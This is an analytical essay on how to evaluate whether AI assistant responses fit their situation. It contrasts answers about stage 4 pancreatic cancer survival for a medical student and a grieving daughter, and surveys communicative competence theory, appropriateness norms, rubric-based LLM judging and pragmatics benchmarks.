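# Measuring the Contextual Appropriateness of AI Assistants' Responses

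## What does it mean for a response to fit its situation?

The contextual appropriateness of an AI assistant's response is how well it suits the setting, the people taking part, what they want from the exchange and the norms they share. Developers mostly test whether responses are true and whether they cause or assist harm, but a response can pass both tests and still be unsuitable for the person who asked.

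Suppose two people put the same question to an assistant: how long do people with stage 4 pancreatic cancer live? Stage 4 means that the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. One of the two is a medical student revising for an exam. The other is a woman whose father received the diagnosis yesterday. The assistant might give an answer dense with figures:

> Five-year relative survival is about 3%. Median overall survival was 5.4 months in a large German cohort (diagnoses 2010–2017) and 9.2 to 11.1 months with first-line combination chemotherapy in the NAPOLI-3 trial. Daraxonrasib, which US regulators approved in August 2026, raised the median in previously treated patients to 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months with chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.40).

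Or it might give a brief one:

> I'm sorry. This is a serious illness, and people often live for months rather than years, though some live longer and treatment can help. Averages can't predict what will happen to one person, and the doctors will be able to say more once they know which treatments are possible. I can go through the figures if you'd like, or help you think of questions for the next appointment.

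Both answers are true. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, reports five-year relative survival of 3.4 percent once pancreatic cancer has spread to distant sites, and states that group statistics cannot predict one patient's outcome. Damm, Heinig and colleagues (2025) report the German median in *Trends in the Treatment and Survival of Pancreatic Cancer*, which used insurance claims to follow 12,965 patients with metastatic disease. *Current Systemic Treatment Options for Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* gives the NAPOLI-3 medians. The FDA's approval announcement gives the survival figures for daraxonrasib, and Wahner (2026) adds the hazard ratio in *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*. The ratio means roughly that patients on the drug died at 40 percent of the rate of patients on chemotherapy.

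The dense answer suits the student, since the brief one would offer condolences but no information to write down. The medians in the dense answer differ widely, and an examiner might well ask why. They differ partly because the patients received different treatment. About 38 percent of the metastatic patients whom Damm and colleagues followed had no surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy in the year after diagnosis, whereas everyone in NAPOLI-3 had combination chemotherapy.

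The daughter would have to work out which of half a dozen numbers applies to her father, and she could easily get it wrong. The most hopeful figure, 13.2 months, comes from patients who had already had at least one treatment. The drug is approved for these patients and for those who cannot take multi-drug chemotherapy, and as of late November 2026 it was still in trials as a first treatment. She can take in the brief answer, which is honest about the poor outlook and leaves the next step to her.

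A considerate answer sometimes includes numbers. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* reports a survey of 524 patients at seven Dutch hospitals. A large minority, 25 to 31 percent, preferred not to know their life expectancy or their risk of dying within a given period. Relatives may differ from patients. According to *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, families often want more prognostic information than patients do when death is imminent, though a daughter one day after the diagnosis is in a different position. In *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists*, participants recommended asking people how much they want to know and giving examples of what a doctor could tell them. The brief answer offers to go through the figures because, without that offer,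 it would fit only a daughter who would rather not hear them.

Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to handle a similar case in much the same way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company intends Claude to behave, describes a person with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk it over without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. According to the document, Claude may need to find out gently what the person wants to know.

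### Fit, truth and harm

Appropriateness, or fit, is how well a response suits the setting, participants, purpose and norms of its conversation. The idea has roots in the linguist Dell Hymes's work on what competent speakers know. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) base their account on such norms and observe that behaviour suited to a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a customer-service representative. A response is correct if what it states is true and answers the question. It is harmless if it avoids causing harm or helping someone else to cause it.

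The difference between fit and correctness is clearest in utterances that are neither true nor false, such as questions. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives the example of "Can I have your phone number?", which is fine at the end of a pleasant conversation but out of place when asked of a stranger on the subway.

A text can also be correct but unsuited to its situation. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) are building a benchmark for AI systems in language teaching. Their paper, *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, mentions a job application with flawless grammar but a tone too informal for an employer. A tutor that checks only grammar would miss the problem with the tone.

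A response can also be fitting but false, as when someone politely says they love a present they dislike. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that many people think such lies are acceptable, but still want Claude not to tell them. They do allow false statements that nobody takes as sincere. For example, if a user asks Claude to play a role, the character may say false things because both sides know that Claude is not asserting them.

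A response can be harmless and still not fit its situation. Askell and colleagues discuss the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", which a developer might well think safe. An assistant that followed it in every case would make some referrals that don't help the person. The medical student who asked about survival rates and got the number of a counselling service would not have been harmed, but would still lack an answer.

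The three qualities also overlap, because true statements can mislead. The daughter could read the dense answer, fix on the 13.2 months and believe that her father can expect the same, even though a fact-checker would find no error in the answer. Askell and colleagues count technically true statements and selective emphasis as means of deception when the aim is to create a false impression. An assistant might give her the dense answer without that aim, but her mistaken belief would be the same.

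A badly fitting answer can also do harm. Garcia and colleagues imagine a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after them and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be reasonable for most people who might send that message, but it can strengthen this patient's delusion. Even if the assistant recognises that the belief is false, it still has to decide how to respond. Psychiatrists may acknowledge how much a delusion matters to the patient, challenge it or change the subject, and Garcia and colleagues hold that any of these can be right depending on the patient's needs. They add that the patient may well find the reinforcing answer appropriate, which is a reason not to equate fit with the user's approval.

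Garcia and colleagues go further and treat falsehood as one way of being inappropriate. This has some merit, since wrong figures would serve the student badly. But including truth in a measure of fit makes scores harder to interpret, because a low mark could mean a wrong number or a cold tone, and a developer would need to know which.

The distinction matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because some developers now rely heavily on a model's judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a constitution of standalone principles with one that mostly explains reasons, keeping firm rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. Good conduct should therefore vary with the case. Askell and colleagues accept that this approach gives up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

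### How developers and researchers evaluate assistants

Much of the field describes good behaviour in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab et al., 2025) calls these "context-less and generic values". It gives the example of a hypothetical counselling assistant that might need to favour individual therapy in the United States, but support involving family and community in China. The criticism seems too strong for helpfulness, which many people already define by reference to the user. For instance, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls an output helpful when it addresses the user's underlying intent, and notes that a technically correct answer can fail by being too long or by misunderstanding what the user wants.

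The simplest method is to check responses against an answer key written in advance. Checking free text takes some interpretation, and evaluators often give the job to another language model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) includes a prompt for such a model. The grading model receives a question, an answer, some background text and sometimes an ideal answer, and checks whether the answer is complete and whether it contradicts the background text. The prompt calls the background text "context", meaning source material that contains the facts, not who is asking or why. If the answer key for the cancer question is a five-year survival of 3.4 percent, the dense answer passes and the brief one fails, whichever of the two people asked.

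In a preference comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train models towards the kind of response people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Comparisons can capture qualities that nobody knows how to specify in an answer key, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends them for helpfulness because it is subjective and depends on context. But a rater who sees only the prompt has to imagine the context. If one rater pictures a student and another pictures a frightened relative, they may choose different responses even though they agree about what each person needs.

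To test for harm, testers write prompts meant to draw out dangerous instructions, abuse or private information, and people review the borderline cases. Language models also do some of the scoring. In the scoring prompt from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a model reads the user's prompt and the response and answers yes or no on six criteria: helpfulness, explanation, refusal, warnings, safety and cultural sensitivity. Cultural sensitivity comes closest to fit, but it covers only how the response handles cultural information in the prompt. Both cancer answers should pass on safety, so that result gives no reason to prefer one of them for either asker.

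An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare responses. Many evaluators give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and other work that has no single right answer. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) adapts rubrics to score explanations. The evaluator first identifies the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation, then makes a series of yes-or-no judgments. The first of these excludes any explanation that lacks either an action or a reason for it. The rest must meet six requirements, including conciseness, coherence and appropriateness, and an explanation that fails any of them is bad. Those that pass go through further checks, such as whether they offer evidence and whether that evidence is plausible.

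Weights turn such judgments into a score. A rubric for the cancer question might award five points for the five-year survival rate, three for a median survival time and two for a warning that averages do not predict individual outcomes. The dense answer would earn eight points out of ten and the brief answer two, which is a sensible ranking for the student. A judge that applied the rubric faithfully would give the same scores if the daughter had asked, and cases like this lead critics to say that rubrics fail to measure fit. But a rubric writer with the daughter in mind could have given most of the points for acknowledging her situation and letting her choose how much to hear, and the brief answer would have scored higher.

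A criterion called "appropriateness" may measure something narrower than whether a response fits its situation. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a judge prompt that scores "Appropriateness" from 0 to 5, according to whether tone and style suit the content and purpose. The judge receives only the response, without the question. It could detect a joke in the middle of the survival figures, but not that the figures had gone to the wrong person.

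Evaluators check whether ratings are consistent by comparing raters, human or model, with one another. Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict, and Cohen's kappa corrects that share for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge ten responses, each calls eight of them fitting, and they give the same verdict on eight. Percentage agreement is 80 percent, but chance alone would produce 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Both numbers measure reliability, which is how far a score would stay the same with other raters. Reliable ratings can still lack validity, which is how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Two careful judges using the survival-rate rubric could reach a kappa of 1 and agree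 every time that the daughter should get the dense answer.

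## Which features of a situation decide what is appropriate?

Two judges who always agree that the daughter should get the dense answer are consistent but wrong. Explaining their mistake requires identifying which facts about her situation bear on the answer. Her father's diagnosis yesterday is one such fact, while the phone she is using presumably isn't. Linguists and anthropologists have tried to identify the relevant facts since the 1960s by studying how people talk to one another. Dell Hymes's list is the best known.

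### Hymes and communicative competence

*Dell Hymes and communicative competence* explains that Hymes, a linguistic anthropologist, meant his idea of competence as an alternative to Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky used "competence" for an ideal speaker's knowledge of a language, above all its grammar. He separated it from performance, which is what people actually say, including slips and the effects of distraction and limited memory. His definition of competence left out whether a sentence suits the occasion. Hymes objected that speakers have to learn this too. A child who had mastered only the grammar could form any sentence but wouldn't know which one to say at a funeral. Hymes called the wider ability, which includes grammar, communicative competence.

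He proposed four questions about an utterance: whether it is possible (the rules of the language allow it), whether it is feasible (people can produce and understand it), whether it is appropriate to its context, and whether people actually say it. An utterance can meet some of these conditions and not others. "The drug the trial the hospital ran tested failed" is grammatical, but few listeners could follow it. "I wish you numerous further birthdays" is grammatical, easy to follow and suitably warm, but nobody says it.

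Hymes's question about appropriateness allows for degrees. In the version quoted in *Appropriateness in context* (Fetzer, 2015), he asks "whether and to what extent" something is "suitable, effective, or the like" in a context. Grammar doesn't allow for degrees, because a sentence either follows the rules or breaks them. An utterance can also be appropriate even if it is ungrammatical by the rules of Standard English. Fetzer's example is "you ain't done nothing yet", which breaks those rules. Speakers of several other varieties accept it, as do speakers of Standard English in informal conversation.

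Language models learn from a large body of human writing, which most directly shows what people actually say. It helps a model judge what is appropriate only to the extent that it also shows who was addressing whom, and why. For example, an answer may be typical of what people write about pancreatic cancer and still be the wrong thing to tell a patient's daughter.

Hymes wanted researchers to find out what a community considers appropriate by taking part in its everyday life, observing how people talk and interviewing them about it. *Ethnography of Communication* (2008) traces this method to a 1962 paper in which he called for linguistics to study language as part of social life as well as a formal system. Goodwin and Duranti (1992), in *Rethinking context*, describe a similar appeal by Hymes and the linguist John Gumperz in the mid-1960s. The unit of study is the speech event, an activity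 such as a trial, a sermon or a phone call that has its own rules for talk. If a remark passes without comment at one event and causes offence at another, the researcher looks for the difference between the events that explains why.

### The SPEAKING grid

Hymes sorted the components of a speech event under eight headings whose initials spell SPEAKING.

Setting is the time and place, and scene is the kind of occasion people take it to be. A scene can change while the setting stays the same. *Ethnography of speaking* gives the example of a joke that turns a serious scene into a light one, which can work in some circumstances but not at a funeral or in court. Participants are the people who speak and listen, and their roles at the time affect how they talk. A teacher doesn't talk to a student the way two sisters talk on the phone. Ends are what the participants want from the event and what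 the community expects to come of it. In a trial, for example, the community expects a verdict, while the defendant mainly wants to go free.

Act sequence covers what people say, how they say it and in what order. Key is the tone or spirit, which can make the same words praise or mockery. Instrumentalities are the channel, such as speech or writing, and the language, dialect or register. Norms include rules of interaction, such as who may interrupt, and rules of interpretation, such as what a long silence means. Genre is the type of event or text, such as a lecture, a prayer or a job interview.

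Fetzer puts most weight on genre because people use it to judge what to expect from the other features of a situation. In every kind of interview, one side asks and the other answers, but the manner varies. The BBC requires its political interviewers to be neutral. Fetzer thinks similar neutrality suits medical interviews, although the doctor has to do more to look after the relationship with the patient.

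The table fills in the grid for the two people who asked about stage 4 pancreatic cancer. The last column shows where an evaluator could find each entry. Some entries are in the transcript, which here is one question. Others might come from the product or its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything.

| Item | The student | The daughter | Where an evaluator could find it |
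|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and scene | Revision before an exam; routine | The day after her father's diagnosis; grave | Neither, though a revision app makes the routine scene likelier |
| Participants | A future doctor and an assistant | A patient's relative and an assistant, with the patient absent | Product, if it serves only one group; otherwise neither |
| Ends | To learn the figures and be able to explain them | To understand what may happen, at a pace she can bear | Product, in part; otherwise neither |
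| Act sequence | One direct question with nothing before it | The same | Transcript |
| Key | Matter-of-fact | Frightened, behind neutral wording | Neither |
| Instrumentalities | Typed English with one medical term | The same | Transcript for the language, product for the channel |
| Norms | Be exact and skip the condolences | Find out how much she wants to know before giving figures | System prompt, if the developer wrote them down; otherwise neither |
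| Genre | Exam revision | A talk about a relative's prognosis | Product, if it serves one purpose; otherwise neither |

The transcript contains the act sequence and most of the instrumentalities, which are the same for both askers. It contains none of the differences that make the dense answer right for one asker and wrong for the other. For a general-purpose assistant with a generic system prompt, an evaluator wouldn't find those differences in the prompt either.

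A more specialised product would help, but it can still mislead. Leibo and colleagues distinguish a person's social identity, which changes slowly if at all, from a social role, which depends on the situation and can change quickly. A medical student might open the same revision app on Monday as a student and on Tuesday as a daughter with a question about her father. An evaluator who filled in the grid from the name of the app would get her role wrong on Tuesday.

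The user can also supply the missing entries. If the daughter had begun with "my dad got the diagnosis yesterday", most of her column would have been in the transcript. Fetzer, drawing on Gumperz, describes context as partly what people bring into a conversation and partly what they bring out by what they say. By 1992, Goodwin and Duranti saw research moving towards accounts in which context develops through the interaction. The grid therefore needs to be updated as the conversation continues. If the daughter accepts the offer to go through the figures, her ends have changed, and the next reply should include several of the numbers that were out of place in the first.

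### Keeping track of the conversation

Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, ask what an assistant would need to keep up with such changes. They borrow three ideas from the philosophy of language and linguistics. Common ground is the information that people in a conversation assume they share. If two friends have agreed that tomorrow will be sunny, either can build on that without repeating it. The conversational scoreboard, which the philosopher David Lewis compared to a baseball scoreboard, is a wider record of the conversation, including who has been mentioned and what each speaker may now do. The question under discussion is whatever the participants are trying to settle at that point. When friends are choosing a restaurant, "my knee is hurting" is relevant because it suggests going somewhere close by, while a fact about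 the longest road in the United States is irrelevant.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick use these ideas to derive eleven desiderata, which they call CONTEXT-ALIGN. Most of them concern the running record. An assistant should interpret words such as "here" and "tall" by the current situation, since a tall five-year-old is much shorter than a tall basketball player. It should manage the common ground, keep separate conversations apart, update the scoreboard and repair it after a breakdown, follow the question under discussion, and incorporate corrections without making the user start again. It should also understand and convey implied meanings as people do, and remember what is relevant from earlier conversations, within privacy limits.

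The remaining four are more relevant to the cancer question. Where the audience, register or norms are unclear, the assistant should infer them or ask. It should say when it may have misunderstood. Users should be able to find out how it understands the situation, so that they can correct any mistake. And following ethical principles such as honesty and compassion should not impair communication disproportionately. To show how people balance ethics and communication, Sterken and Kirkpatrick mention a doctor who withholds a terminal diagnosis out of compassion and so says less than the conversation would normally require. The example is debatable, since the patient may want to know. The brief answer withholds less than the doctor does, because it tells the daughter that the outlook is poor and leaves the figures for her to request.

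Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that the design of current models may prevent full conversational alignment. Their first argument is that a model reads a conversation as a single string of text with a maximum length, called the context window. Once the conversation exceeds that length, the earliest parts drop out, and the model may fail to identify whom "he" refers to or may contradict its earlier advice. Developers can enlarge the window, replace old turns with summaries, or store details elsewhere for the model to retrieve. But a model that retains a lot may mix up topics the user would keep separate, for instance by answering a billing question with steps for fixing a software bug discussed earlier.

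They call this context collapse, a term from research on broadcasting and social media. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael used to speak differently to Black and white audiences. When radio and television began broadcasting his speeches to both at once, he had to choose one style, and he kept the one he used with Black audiences.

Suppose that a week after her first question the daughter wants help with a card for her father's birthday. An assistant that had forgotten everything might wish him many more years. One that drew too freely on what it remembered might write about his illness when she wanted a joke about his golf. People face the same tension and manage it by working out what is relevant at the moment. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's argument doesn't show that a model can't learn to do this too. They themselves describe how attention, a central mechanism in these models, weighs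 the relevance of each word to the others, however far apart they are. A model may receive a conversation as one string and still distinguish the topics within it.

Their second argument is about prompts. People talking to each other build up shared context gradually and mostly without noticing, while a person using a chatbot often has to state it all at the start, including who the model should be, who the answer is for and how formal it should be. Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that models then treat this opening context as fixed, even when the user's goals have changed. The daughter's question in the table supports the first half of this argument, because it leaves out nearly all of that context. The second half is a claim about how models behave, but the evidence given for it is a set of hypothetical exchanges in which a model "might" go wrong.

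They also argue that training gives a model a fixed persona, which it carries into situations that call for another. A professor can joke at a conference dinner and be formal in a lecture the next morning, whereas a model keeps the same corporate manner in both settings. They overstate some details, such as the claim that nobody can get a language model to be sarcastic without jailbreaking it (tricking it into breaking its rules). Anyone can check this by asking an assistant to be sarcastic. It is more plausible that assistants have a default manner, and that users get it when they don't know to ask for a different one or are too upset to think of it.

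They propose, among other remedies, that assistants check their understanding more often. This has drawbacks too. If an assistant asked everyone who had a question about cancer survival why they wanted to know, the student would find it tiresome and the daughter might feel she had to justify herself. The brief answer avoids this because it includes an offer instead of a question.

### Where norms come from

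Hymes's grid has a heading for norms, and CONTEXT-ALIGN requires assistants to follow them, but neither explains why a community has the norms it has. Leibo and colleagues propose that norms are maintained by sanctioning, which covers any word or action that conveys approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown or a honk of the horn. People learn from one another what to sanction, and keep doing so largely because others did it before. When a pattern of sanctioning has spread among people who don't know one another, the behaviour it encourages is a norm.

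Unlike with strangers, what is appropriate between friends or family members depends on their own history together. Leibo and colleagues apply this distinction to AI products. An assistant that provides a service is somewhat like a shopkeeper with a customer, so the norms for strangers apply. A companion chatbot has to act more like a friend because it builds a relationship with one user.

They list five properties that a theory of appropriateness should explain. One is dependence on context, which they divide into the situation, people's identities and roles, and culture. The situation includes how the other person feels, so it may be inappropriate to raise a difficult topic with someone who is sad, frightened or in pain. The daughter raised the topic herself, so changing the subject would not suit her either. Small differences in role can also matter. For example, a man may joke critically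 about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped.

Leibo and colleagues also describe norms as arbitrary, meaning that the community could have settled on something else. People care intensely about some arbitrary norms. Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. If norms are arbitrary in this sense, an assistant can't work them out from first principles and has to learn them from the people who hold them.

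This seems less true of the cancer case. Communities differ in how they break bad news, but the dense answer is a problem partly because the daughter may take 13.2 months as a forecast for her father, and she could do that whatever her community approves of. Leibo and colleagues allow that some norms, such as those that reduce harm, may not be arbitrary. Fit therefore depends on what people can understand and bear, as well as on what they approve of.

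Appropriate behaviour is also mostly automatic, and people start to deliberate when they are unsure of the norms. Leibo and colleagues take two examples from the philosopher Peter Railton. In the first, two colleagues hurrying across a campus keep up a conversation, and it never occurs to them to mention that the senior one will have a say in the other's promotion. In the second, a traveller stranded overnight in Dallas phones an old friend there without hesitating, stays the night, and helps herself to breakfast but leaves her friend's diaries on the shelf. If she were stranded in Tokyo, where she also has a friend, she would hesitate to phone because she wouldn't know how he or his partner might react.

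The last two properties are that norms can change quickly and that people sanction those who break them. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority had grown to about a quarter of the group. A list of norms can therefore go out of date, along with any evaluation built on it.

One way to model how people decide what to do uses three questions adapted from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? A language model answers the questions in turn, and its last answer is the action. For an assistant, the second question is unusually open because the same model may be a tutor in one product and a customer-service clerk in another.

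### Norms that nobody can write down

Leibo and colleagues divide norms into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, have a wording that the whole community shares. Implicit norms have no standard wording, though people largely agree on what breaks them. One example is how far apart to stand or sit during a conversation. A 1982 study found that Japanese people sat farther apart than Americans, who sat farther apart than Venezuelans, yet few people in any of these groups could state the correct distance. Similarly, diners in countries where people tip know that leaving nothing is rude and can tell a mean tip from a generous one, but no formula gives the right amount, which depends on the restaurant, the service and much else.

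The two kinds of norm can conflict. Where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, everyone may expect drivers to do 75. Leibo and colleagues think that people usually follow the implicit norm when nobody is watching, but may follow the law when there is a real prospect of punishment. They also think proverbs are too simple for most real situations, because a proverb has to be short enough to remember. The one-line rule about always recommending professional help, which Askell and colleagues criticise, has the same weakness.

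They explain the difference between the two kinds of norm by comparing people to language models. An explicit norm works like an instruction in a prompt, which guides behaviour while it is present. An implicit norm works like the network's training, which shapes every response without appearing in the text. If the comparison holds for assistants, a developer who writes "be sensitive when users receive bad news" has supplied only the explicit part, and the model's response will depend on what it has learned about sensitivity.

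The line between explicit and implicit norms is less sharp than these examples suggest. Someone who can't state the norm for tipping can still give a range, a few typical cases and some exceptions, and a newcomer who read these would get most tips roughly right. An implicit norm has no single agreed wording, but it may still be possible to describe it usefully, or to test whether a response meets it by asking people who know it.

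### Appropriateness and alignment

Leibo and colleagues present appropriateness as a better goal than alignment. They say alignment is usually seen as the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the intention of the person it acts for. Applied to a whole society, this view suggests that people share some deep objective, perhaps without knowing it, and that their disagreements come from misunderstanding. Leibo and colleagues' clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" from 2004, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together.

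They doubt that any such objective exists. They think people will keep disagreeing about basic values, and that societies hold together anyway because they have ways of containing conflict, such as courts, elections and good manners. Two colleagues of different religions can share an office for years if both know which topics to avoid. A developer who accepts this view will stop looking for values that everyone shares and try to build systems that behave acceptably in many communities with different standards.

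No single standard of behaviour suits every product. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, both running on the same model. Either app could do the other's job, but a user who opens the comedy app has accepted a different set of norms. If they ask it for help with a printer, they have little reason to complain when it makes a joke. The choice of app is part of the context, although it never appears in the text of the conversation. They think a model that behaved the same way in every app would satisfy nobody because it would be trying to please everyone.

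The contrast with alignment makes little difference for the cancer question. The daughter did not intend to receive a hazard ratio, so a system that understood her intention would also give her the brief answer. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that one line of alignment research is closer to their own view. It aims to align systems with the objectives of the people who develop and deploy them, so it can allow for refusing a user's immoral requests. They regard "pluralistic alignment", which tries to account for people with conflicting perspectives, as still very different from their proposal.

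The two approaches give different results when the people concerned want different things. Leibo and colleagues give the example of "men should protect women", a sentence that is inappropriate in a culture that objects to treating the sexes differently but appropriate in one that prizes chivalry. Even in the first culture, a medieval knight in a fantasy story may say it. A system that obeyed its user would say whatever the user liked, and one that looked for a value common to both cultures might not find one. An appropriate system would adapt to each setting, but unless something else restrained it, it would adapt to bad norms as readily as good ones.

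### From description to measurement

Hymes designed his grid to describe speech events, and it has no scores, no weights to show which faults matter most, and no threshold for how much misfit is too much. Suppose an evaluator gave a response one point for each of the eight items it suits. The dense answer would reasonably score low for the daughter, with perhaps two points for answering her question and being in a language she reads. But if she knows no Finnish, a Finnish translation of the brief answer would still score seven, because it would fail only on instrumentalities. Requiring all eight points would rule out the Finnish reply, but it would also rule out a reply in a slightly stiff tone.

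Fetzer's analysis of a real exchange has the same difficulty. In a 1990 BBC interview, Jonathan Dimbleby drew a conclusion from something Tony Blair, then a shadow minister, had said, and Blair replied that "with respect" it was "absolutely nonsense". Fetzer judges the reply appropriate in that it came where an answer was due and "with respect" softened it, but it still threatened Dimbleby's standing. Fetzer says an utterance can be fully appropriate, fully inappropriate or somewhere in between, but doesn't explain how to place one on that scale. Fetzer also holds that the conditions for appropriateness depend on genre. If so, weights that suited political interviews would probably be wrong for conversations about a prognosis, and an evaluator would need a new set for each genre.

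CONTEXT-ALIGN is hard to score for a different reason. It lists abilities an assistant should have, and one response gives little evidence about most of them. A single reply to the cancer question doesn't show whether the assistant would take a correction well or remember the conversation next week. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also don't specify what counts as passing, and use phrases such as "adequately manage" and "disproportionate cost". They regard existing tests of implied and figurative meaning as a first step and call for further benchmarks on whether models recognise speech acts such as requests and promises.

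Leibo and colleagues come closest to something a researcher could measure. Under their definition, choosing action *a* over action *a′* in a context *c* is normative if at least one widespread convention encourages choosing *a* over *a′* or discourages choosing *a′* over *a*. This closely resembles a preference comparison between two responses, except that the definition includes the context and the verdict depends on what the community would approve of, regardless of what the individual rater likes.

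Researchers can collect such verdicts. Leibo and colleagues describe a study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd among the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who sometimes raid other groups for cattle. Mathew and Boyd told participants about a warrior who had failed to contribute to a raid and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or stop their daughter from marrying him. Participants endorsed these sanctions more often when the warrior was a coward than when he was unskilled. An evaluator could test the cancer answers in a similar way, by describing the daughter's situation and asking people whether they would disapprove of someone who gave her the dense one.

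The definition still doesn't guarantee a single verdict. An action needs only one convention in its favour, so conflicting conventions can make both options normative. On the road with the 65-mile limit, driving at 65 is normative because of the law, and driving at 75 is normative because other drivers expect it. The conventions probably favour a single response to the student and a single response to the daughter, but they might conflict for a medical student whose own father is ill.

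These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to find out what an evaluation has left out, because a checklist needs no weights for that. The task, audience and purpose that Galvan-Sosa and colleagues ask for at the start of their rubric cover much of what Hymes meant by genre, participants and ends. A rater who compares two responses to a prompt with no other context can see the act sequence and the language but must guess the rest. The judge in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* has even less information, because it sees only the response.

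The grid doesn't show whether an omission affects the scores. Setting, for example, can be vital at a funeral but irrelevant when someone asks for a train time. Fetzer also notes that context has no natural boundary, so no evaluation could include all of it. But after filling in the grid, an evaluator can add one missing entry and collect the ratings again to see whether they change. For the cancer question, the first entry to try is who is asking.

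## Do pragmatics benchmarks measure appropriateness?

Pragmatics is the study of how meaning and suitability depend on context as well as on words. Researchers in the field have built dozens of benchmarks, or fixed sets of test items, for language models. A typical item describes two people and what has just happened to them, then asks about something one of them says. Most items test whether a model understands what somebody meant, but a model can understand a remark without knowing how to answer it appropriately.

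### Implied meanings, speech acts and politeness

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by saying as much as the listener needs and no more. These expectations, known as Grice's maxims, let listeners work out the things a speaker implies without saying, which Grice called implicatures. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks "Do you sell paste?" and hears "I sell rubber cement". The answer implies that the seller has no paste, because it would be an odd reply otherwise.

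Speakers can also break a maxim openly and rely on the listener to notice. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) includes a test item in which a woman in a coffee shop asks her friend about the man the friend was with the night before. The friend replies that the latte is unbelievable, meaning she doesn't want to talk about him.

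The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning and requesting. The form of a sentence may not match the act. "Can you open the window?" has the form of a question about ability, but people mostly use it as a request.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory explains why people are so often indirect. Everyone has "face", a public self-image, and requests and criticisms threaten it. Brown and Levinson describe four ways of handling the threat. Suppose a student has missed a lecture and wants to borrow a classmate's notes:

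- Direct, or "bald on-record": "Lend me your notes."
- Positive politeness, which affirms the listener: "You take the best notes in the class. Can I borrow them?"
- Negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "Sorry to bother you, but could I possibly borrow your notes for an hour?"
- Off-record, which only hints: "I missed Tuesday's lecture."

According to the summary of the theory in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), the choice depends on the two people's relative power, the social distance between them and the size of the request. The student can be blunt with her sister but not with her professor, and she would be careful even with her sister if she wanted to borrow a car for a month.

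Politeness theory comes closer to appropriateness than Grice's maxims do, because it predicts that the same words will suit one listener and offend another. But it covers only part of appropriateness, since an assistant could politely give the daughter a hazard ratio and the response would still be inappropriate.

### What the benchmarks ask

Ma and colleagues surveyed 57 papers that offer resources for testing pragmatics. Some test words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "here" and "you". Others test implicature, presupposition (what an utterance takes for granted), speech acts, or how sentences relate to each other. The last group, which Ma and colleagues call social pragmatics, deals with norms, power and culture. Only 11 of the 57 include languages other than English.

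Multiple choice is a common format for pragmatics benchmarks. Other tests have a model answer open questions, decide whether one sentence follows from another, classify the emotion in a message or caption an image. In reference games, a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener picks it out. Researchers mostly score the results automatically, by comparing a model's answer with a label or its text with a reference text. Ma and colleagues point out that such scores can miss politeness and empathy, for which some researchers still use human raters. They also find that most tasks cover one or a few phenomena at a time.

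Three items show how much the tasks differ. One, from Hu and colleagues, tests comprehension. A man called Nate is heading for the front door when his wife points to the full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The model chooses among four interpretations: she wants him to take the garbage out, tell her his plans, bring his friends over, or spend more time with the family.

In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) have models label Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite, which means polite in form but rude in meaning. In one dialogue, somebody arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and blames the traffic. A friend replies that such a busy person shows the restaurant great respect by coming at all.

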